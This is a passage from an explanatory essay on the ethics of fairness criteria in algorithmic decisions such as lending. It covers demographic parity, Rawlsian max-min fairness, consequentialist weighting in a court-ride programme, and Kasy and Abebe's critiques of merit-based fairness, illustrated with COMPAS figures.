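Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, examine the second reading more closely. ("Statistical parity" is another name for demographic parity.) They distinguish the potential people are born with from the abilities they later develop. They discuss an example by Reuben Binns in which women have repaid loans less often than men. Lenders may have been more willing to let men pay late, in which case the records misrepresent women's ability to repay. Or more women than men may be single parents, which actually makes it harder for them to repay.

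An argument from responsibility holds that people shouldn't lose out because of unjust circumstances they didn't choose. If women and men are born with equal potential, this seems to imply that the lender should approve them at equal rates, whether faulty records or social injustice explains the gap between them. Hertweck and colleagues consider this the most plausible moral rule behind demographic parity, but reject it as a general rule because of two counterexamples.

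In the first case, discrimination has left one group living near polluting factories, so more of its children will be born with a severe disease. A treatment during pregnancy prevents the disease but causes regular migraines, and a perfect test shows who needs it. Equalizing treatment rates between the groups would mean withholding the treatment from someone who needs it or giving it to someone who doesn't. Either would make someone worse off and no one better off, even though injustice caused the disparity.

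The second example shows that equal rates may be right even without past injustice. After a flood, a program sends rescue drones where they will save the most lives, which is the crowded city. One group mostly lives there, while the other has settled in the suburbs by preference. Hertweck and colleagues think the suburban group should have a more equal chance of rescue, even if this saves fewer lives. They admit this example is less conclusive than the first, and a utilitarian would reject it.

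Lending partly resembles both examples. A loan harms a borrower who defaults, so a lender with perfect foresight would do best for its applicants by approving all those who would repay and no one else. A real lender can only estimate each applicant's chance of repaying, and if it has money for only 500 loans, it must refuse people who would benefit, as the rescuers must. Past injustice is therefore a reason to consider equal approval rates, but the lender also has to work out how the extra loans would affect the people who get them.

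### The worst-off group

Max-min fairness has a different justification. In Hertweck and colleagues' summary, Rawls accepts inequalities that reflect people's natural talents and motivation, provided that the class they were born into does not influence those inequalities and that society's institutions give the least advantaged people the best possible prospects. Max-min fairness applies the second condition to a policy.

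Applying Rawls to a lender extends his theory a long way, because he was writing about the main institutions of a society and did not define the least advantaged by gender. When the lender with money for 500 loans adopts max-min fairness, it moves 100 loans from high-income men to low-income women. Low-income men still get no loans. In this example they would gain nothing on average from a loan, but if loans did help them, a follower of Rawls would probably object to grouping them with richer men.

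The argument fits public programmes better. Frauen and colleagues suggest value fairness for governments that use scholarships, job training or free health insurance to promote historically underrepresented groups. A government has more responsibility than a bank for how well its citizens do, and can pay for the policy through taxes.

### Waiting for better data

If a lender accepts these arguments but waits for data free of bias, its old policy will usually keep deciding who gets loans in the meantime. Waiting doesn't fill the gaps in the repayment data either. The lender should therefore compare a new rule learned from flawed data with the discriminatory rule it would replace. Women's average benefit is 1.8 under the invented lender's old policy and 3.67 under the best policy with equal approval rates, so women miss out on a total benefit of about 750 for every 1,000 applicants while the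 lender waits.

This favours action fairness, because a lender can check approval rates before it has reliable repayment data. But a new rule can be worse than the old one. When the invented lender deleted gender and retrained, women's approval rate fell from 30% to 25%. A lender that acts early should compare approval rates before it adopts a rule and make some exploratory loans so it can correct the rule later.

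### Accurate predictions first

Jon Kleinberg and his co-authors argued in 2018 that a decision-maker concerned with equity should still train the most accurate predictor possible, using gender if that helps, and should consider equity only when deciding whom to approve, for example by setting a different cut-off for each group.

Suppose the invented lender wants to approve 167 of the 300 low-income women, and rent records divide them into two equal groups with repayment chances of 95% and 75%. If the lender uses the records, it approves all 150 women in the first group and 17 in the second, and about 155 of the 167 repay. If it ignores the records because they are correlated with gender, it has to choose at random, and only about 142 repay. The same number of women get loans either way, but ignoring the records costs the women about 530 in total and the lender about 670.

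This is a strong objection to making predictions less accurate for the sake of fairness, but it is largely consistent with the case for fair policies, since both apply equity to the decision. Bearth and colleagues rank people within their own group, which is close to what Kleinberg and his co-authors recommend. The objection applies more strongly to FairPol, which removes information about gender from the features before it learns a policy, because some of that information may help to identify good borrowers.

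However, different cut-offs for women and men are usually unlawful in lending. A lender that can't use gender in individual decisions has to build any equity requirement into a single rule for everyone, and may have to give up some useful information. The advice also assumes that the lender can train an accurate predictor, which may be impossible if the old policy approved hardly any women.

Like Kleinberg and his co-authors, Corbett-Davies and Goel want accurate predictions, but they recommend a single cut-off for everybody, which leaves less room for equity.

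### Weighing consequences

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues object to fixed fairness constraints because they impose a trade-off regardless of what people prefer. Viviano and Bradic add that such constraints can leave both groups worse off. The alternative is to weight each outcome by its importance and look for the policy with the highest weighted total.

Their main example is free rides to court for clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California, who may go to jail if they miss a hearing. Giving rides to the people whose attendance would improve most per dollar favours those who live near the courthouse, and the county's Vietnamese residents tend to live further away. In an analysis based on 22,283 past cases, this policy would spend an average of $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client on a budget of about $80,000. The analysis assumes that everyone who gets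 a ride attends.

The researchers score a policy by

U(π) = E[r] − Σ λ_g·|c_g(π) − c(π)|.

Here r is the value of each person's outcome, c_g(π) is average spending on group g, and c(π) is average spending on everyone. The weight λ_g sets how much a spending gap matters. Linear programming, a standard optimization method, finds the highest-scoring policy within the budget, usually in a second or two for 1,000 kinds of people.

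To see what weights people might choose, the researchers surveyed 136 Americans about an imaginary place with equal numbers of Black and white residents, where Black residents live further from the court. Most respondents were willing to accept more people going to jail in return for more rides for Black clients. On average, both Democrats and Republicans gave Black clients about half the rides, but opinions varied widely within each party. A fixed rule of equal shares would therefore match the average response but differ from what many respondents preferred.

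If nobody has tried the programme before, the policy has to be learned while it runs:

1. Assign the first few people at random.
2. Estimate how each kind of person responds to each option.
3. Find the policy with the highest score under those estimates.
4. Apply it to the next person, record the result and return to step 2.

One version uses optimistic estimates in step 2, so it tries options that might turn out well. In 2,000 simulations with 1,000 clients each, it did better than a randomized trial during the learning period and produced a better final policy. It spent $2.21 less on Vietnamese clients than the $5 average, compared with $3.36 less when the spending gap had no weight. Vietnamese clients still got only a little over half the average. The researchers chose the weight, and a higher one would have narrowed the gap.

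The disagreement with fixed constraints is smaller than it looks, because a penalty with a high enough weight has the same effect as a strict constraint. The penalty resembles the one FairPol places on gaps in group values. At the invented lender, either penalty closes the gap completely or changes nothing, depending on its weight. When applicants vary more, closing each further point of the gap usually requires a larger sacrifice than the last, so a moderate weight closes only part of it.

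The remaining disagreement is about whether fairness should be traded off against other goals. Someone who thinks women have a right to the same treatment as men won't accept a violation of that right just because 136 people, or a bank's directors, set the weight on fairness, λ, too low. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, defend judging policies by their outcomes as a basis for criticizing common fairness definitions. But they acknowledge that uncertainty, subjectivity and the difficulty of adding up different people's interests can make it hard to choose an action this way. A fixed constraint is cruder than a weight, but outsiders can check it more easily.

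### Fair by whose standard

In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) describes a company that promotes the employees it expects to be most profitable. Its program passes over a Black woman because it predicts that she is more likely to have children. An economist finds no discrimination, since the program is maximizing profit as intended. Kasy thinks most definitions of fairness follow the same reasoning, because they count a decision as biased only when it departs from the decision-maker's interests.

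Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, make three objections to such definitions of fairness. The definitions justify any inequality that reflects "merit", meaning whatever the decision-maker wants from people. They also ignore inequality outside the decision and inequality within groups.

The first objection has a simple proof when each applicant is either productive or not. Suppose an employer can predict perfectly which applicants are productive and hires exactly those. Everyone it hires is then equally productive. However unequal the results are, the employer satisfies predictive parity, which requires the people selected from each group to have the same average merit. The proof doesn't extend to merit that comes in degrees. In another of Kasy and Abebe's examples, an employer with perfect predictions hires everyone worth hiring, but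 the people it hires have an average productivity of 2 in one group and 1.5 in the other.

The second objection is that fairness constraints ignore what people have before the decision. In one of Kasy and Abebe's examples, two groups are equally productive but one starts out poorer, and a subsidy leads an employer to hire everyone in the poorer group. Abolishing the subsidy achieves predictive parity but raises the variance of people's final outcomes from 0.19 to 0.5.

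They also compared three versions of the COMPAS scores for reoffending. The first lowers Black defendants' scores by one point and raises white defendants' by one, the second uses the actual scores, and the third predicts perfectly who will reoffend. Each cell gives the figure for Black defendants, then white defendants.

| Scores | Rated medium or high risk | Of those, reoffended | Average jail time |
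|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted by race | 49% / 47% | 67% / 55% | 49 / 37 days |
| Actual | 59% / 35% | 64% / 60% | 53 / 29 days |
| Perfect prediction | 52% / 40% | 100% / 100% | 66 / 43 days |

Predictive parity improves from each row to the next, but the racial gap in jail time nearly doubles between the first row and the second. Perfect prediction leaves that gap almost unchanged and makes jail times much more unequal among individuals. The jail times are estimated on the assumption that nothing unrecorded affected both a defendant's score and time in jail.

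These results count against predictive parity but support action fairness. The adjusted scores have the smallest racial gap in jail time and also come closest to rating both groups as risky at the same rate. Kasy and Abebe acknowledge that such requirements don't refer to merit. The first objection also doesn't apply to value fairness if the lender measures the borrower's benefit, but it applies in full if the lender measures profit, as in the loan simulation by Frauen and colleagues.

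Selecting people by merit is also less harmful in lending than in hiring, because a bad loan hurts the borrower. If the invented lender approved everyone, borrowers would gain 4.4 on average. If it could identify exactly who would repay, the average gain would be 8.6, and the 140 people it refused would each avoid a loss of 30.

The objection about inequality within groups applies to both action and value fairness. A lender could equalize women's and men's average benefit by making more loans to high-income women and none to low-income women.

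Kasy and Abebe finally ask who chooses the objective. They propose measuring power by calculating how much weight a decision-maker would have to give each person's welfare for its decisions to be the best possible. Suppose all loans cost a lender the same, and it approves high-income men, who gain 6 units each, but refuses high-income women, who would gain 8. Its decisions are the best possible only if it values each unit of a man's gain at least a third more than a woman's.

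This works for yes-or-no rules but can mislead when a policy approves applicants with some probability. The formula treats any probability between 0 and 1 as indifference between approving and rejecting. Applied to the invented lender's old policy, it implies that the lender valued low-income women's gains 50% more than high-income men's, although it approved 20% of those women and 90% of those men.

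None of the fairness definitions determines who chooses the objective. A bank that adopts action fairness still chooses the most profitable rule that satisfies it. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) considers a decision-maker whose objective is to reduce inequality, which could describe a public agency but rarely a commercial lender. Somebody outside the bank would have to impose that aim through law, regulation or public ownership.

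Kasy doesn't conclude that bias is unimportant. Someone who cares mainly about inequality still needs to know what causes it. If loan officers hold women to a stricter standard, changing the lending policy can reduce inequality directly, but if employers underpay women, a government might reduce it more by enforcing equal pay than by regulating loans.
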